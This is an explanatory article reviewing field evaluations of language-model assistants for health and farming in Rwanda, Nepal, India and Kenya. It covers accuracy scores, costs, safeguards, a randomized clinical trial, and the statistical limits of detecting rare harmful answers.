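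Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the questions, as did Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. The researchers then drew 524 question-answer pairs at random, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six senior doctors scored the clinician's and the models' answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, missing information, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The researchers dropped 18 pairs that the doctors could not agree on, leaving 401 in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

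These are the models' average scores in English:

| Model | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's output was unusable, but the other four models scored only 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. An answer cost 5.43 US dollars from a general practitioner, 3.80 dollars from a nurse, and less than half a cent from a model. The models' Kinyarwanda answers cost about a quarter more than their English ones because they used more tokens.

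This result is very favourable to the models, and they may compare even better in practice, because the clinicians were simulating a telephone advice service that the health workers don't have. A health worker who can't reach a doctor has to decide alone, and an imperfect answer could improve that decision.

The comparison was less fair to the clinicians in other ways. Each answered 271 questions on average for a fixed fee per answer, which rewards short answers. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including everything important. In a real conversation, the health worker could ask for anything missing.

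The size of the language gap is also uncertain. The English and Kinyarwanda scores came from different questions, so some of the 0.15 points could be due to chance. According to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses the same data, the models' instructions were in English even when the health worker's question was in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues also include DeepSeek R1 in the Kinyarwanda results but say elsewhere that it could not work in the language.

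A high average score can hide a few answers that could kill a patient. If a model scored 4.6 on 103 of the Kinyarwanda questions and 1 on the other two for giving such answers, its average would still be 4.53.

Rutunda and colleagues also trained the health workers to include the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history in their questions. Questions from real visits may leave these out. The study also measured the quality of advice, not what happened to patients. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a follow-up study that records actual consultations between health workers and patients in two other Rwandan districts.

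### Questions about sexual health in Nepal

Answers to the public's own questions in Nepali were much less impressive. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) collected about 14,000 questions between October 2023 and February 2024 from 9,035 people across Nepal, about a fifth of them community health volunteers. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, either alone or after searching 22 booklets, leaflets and training manuals. Health experts judged 35.1 percent of the answers "proper", meaning accurate, adequate and free of major problems with usability or safety.

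The other 65 percent of answers were not necessarily dangerous. An answer could fail for being too long or for recommending a contraceptive that Nepali shops don't sell. If answers passed each of ten checks 90 percent of the time and the failures were independent, only about 35 percent would pass all ten. The safety label covered only bad responses to violence, abuse and mental health problems, such as telling a victim to stay silent. A false statement about a medicine counted as inaccurate instead.

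Searching the Nepali health material made little difference to accuracy but affected usability and safety. The Nepali result came from GPT-3.5, which is far older than the models in the Rwandan study, so it is a poor guide to current models.

### What builders do about mistakes

Builders of assistants often find problems that no test had covered. Dennison and colleagues studied eight deployments in seven countries. Together, the deployments support 18 languages and cover health, farming, education and law. In June and July 2025, the researchers interviewed ten developers and seven subject-matter experts and read documents about the projects. They did not interview patients or farmers. Two of the four researchers had helped build three of the systems but took no part in the interviews.

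Similar words caused some of the most worrying mistakes. VetBot, a livestock assistant in India, returned goat treatments when farmers asked about lambs. The Tamil word for goat is *aadu*, and the study's example term for lamb is *semmari aadu*, so a search can easily confuse them. FarmerChat's speech recognition could mistake "mushroom" for *masoor* (red lentil), and the assistant would then give good advice about the wrong crop.

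Farmers in Tamil Nadu also used local words for "fever" that VetBot did not recognise. The developers added some of these words to the model's instructions, but there were too many to include them all, so they asked farmers to write in standard Tamil. FarmerChat's builders had more resources and made a glossary that maps Bhojpuri words to Hindi, which the models handle better. In Ethiopia they found some support for Amharic but almost none for Oromo.

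The projects used several safeguards, most of which Dennison and colleagues describe without measuring their effect:

| Safeguard | Where | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on documents that experts choose | VetBot, ASHABot, CataractBot | Described, with no error rates |
| Glossary of local words | FarmerChat | Described |
| Tests of speech recognition on farming terms | FarmerChat | Measured, but no scores given |
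| Sorting messages by risk | PROMPTS | About 80 percent go to the AI, with no count of missed emergencies |
| A second model that checks answers | FarmerChat, PROMPTS | Described |
| A doctor's approval of each answer | CataractBot | Described |
| Sending unanswered questions to people | ASHABot | Described as often too slow |
| Limits on what the AI may answer | PROMPTS, ASHABot | Described |

FarmerChat's speech tests come closest to measuring dangerous mistakes. The team compared each new speech recognition system's output with correct transcripts of farmers' recordings, and penalised errors in crops, pests, diseases, units and numbers. The results helped the team choose a system for each language, but the scores are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how often the best system still confuses two crops.

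In PROMPTS, a small classifier screens each message first and sends medical and urgent questions to a human help desk. The team trained it on about 100,000 labelled messages because existing tools failed on texts that mix English with local languages. When the service added Hausa, a person reviewed the model's answers until the developers trusted them, while Swahili answers could go out directly. Limiting what the AI answers makes sense, but the safety of this approach depends on the classifier. If 100 of the 12,000 daily messages were emergencies and the classifier caught 95 percent of them, five women a day would get an automated answer when they needed a person.

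Human help works only if it arrives in time. CataractBot answers questions from about 2,000 eye surgery patients in India, and doctors review every answer before it goes out. Patients accept the delay because they know doctors are busy. ASHABot serves about 5,000 Indian health workers and forwards questions it can't answer to local experts, who have other work and often reply too late. By then, the health worker may have looked elsewhere or left the patient without guidance.

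These safeguards need continuing work. ASHABot couldn't answer questions about a new payment for families with baby girls in Rajasthan until experts noticed the gap and added the policy to its documents. The developers of PROMPTS argue that if they had waited for better commercial models, hundreds of thousands of mothers might have gone without answers for a year. That is a serious argument for using an imperfect system, especially one that sends the riskiest questions to people. But Dennison and colleagues report no health outcomes that could show whether the mothers were better off.

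### A clinical trial in Kenya

Penda Health later tested a new version of its GPT-4o tool in a randomized trial that measured health outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at the 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The tool read the officer's notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days to find out whether treatment had failed, such as when symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care.

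Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics.

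In 2,000 consultations that experts reviewed, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The experts also reviewed 1,000 consultations with red alerts. They rated 42 pieces of advice unsafe or somewhat unsafe, but thought the officers' decisions to follow or disregard the advice were justified in only 284 cases. Better use of the tool might therefore have produced a larger benefit.

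The trial is much better evidence on patients' health than the Rwandan study or the farmers' survey, but it tested an easier situation. The advice went to the officers rather than the patients, so a trained person could reject a wrong answer before it affected a patient. The printed notes from these clinics are also in English, and Penda Health regularly audits its care. A model that is safe in those conditions could still endanger a farmer who asks it about a pesticide in Hausa and has nobody else to consult.

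### Harm that field studies miss

An assistant that gives one deadly answer in 10,000 could pass most of these studies. The chance of finding such an answer among the answers to the 105 Kinyarwanda questions is about 1 percent. A service that answered 9,600 questions a day, about as many as PROMPTS leaves to the AI, would give roughly one deadly answer a day. Experts would have to check about 30,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At the Rwandan study's price of 9.17 dollars per assessment, that would cost about 275,000 dollars for one model in one language.

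Even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect rare harm. It recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the assisted group and 29 in the other group. With only 196 treatment failures in the trial, these unknown outcomes could noticeably change the result.

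Most assistants have no equivalent of the Kenyan phone calls. A chat log can show that a mother received bad advice, but not whether her child later became ill. If the child did, she may never connect the illness with the advice, or she may tell a nurse who has no reason to inform the developer. Satisfaction surveys also miss users who have died or lost their phones.

Studies can also easily miss people who give up on an assistant. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations with only one exchange, which may have removed users who got a useless first answer and left. Dennison and colleagues chose only systems that still had active users.

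An assistant's measured accuracy can rise because the people it serves badly stop using it. Suppose 700 farmers write in standard Tamil and get correct answers 90 percent of the time, while 300 write in a dialect and get correct answers 50 percent of the time. If each farmer asks one question, overall accuracy is 78 percent. If 200 of the dialect speakers stop using the assistant, overall accuracy rises to 85 percent, although neither group gets better answers.
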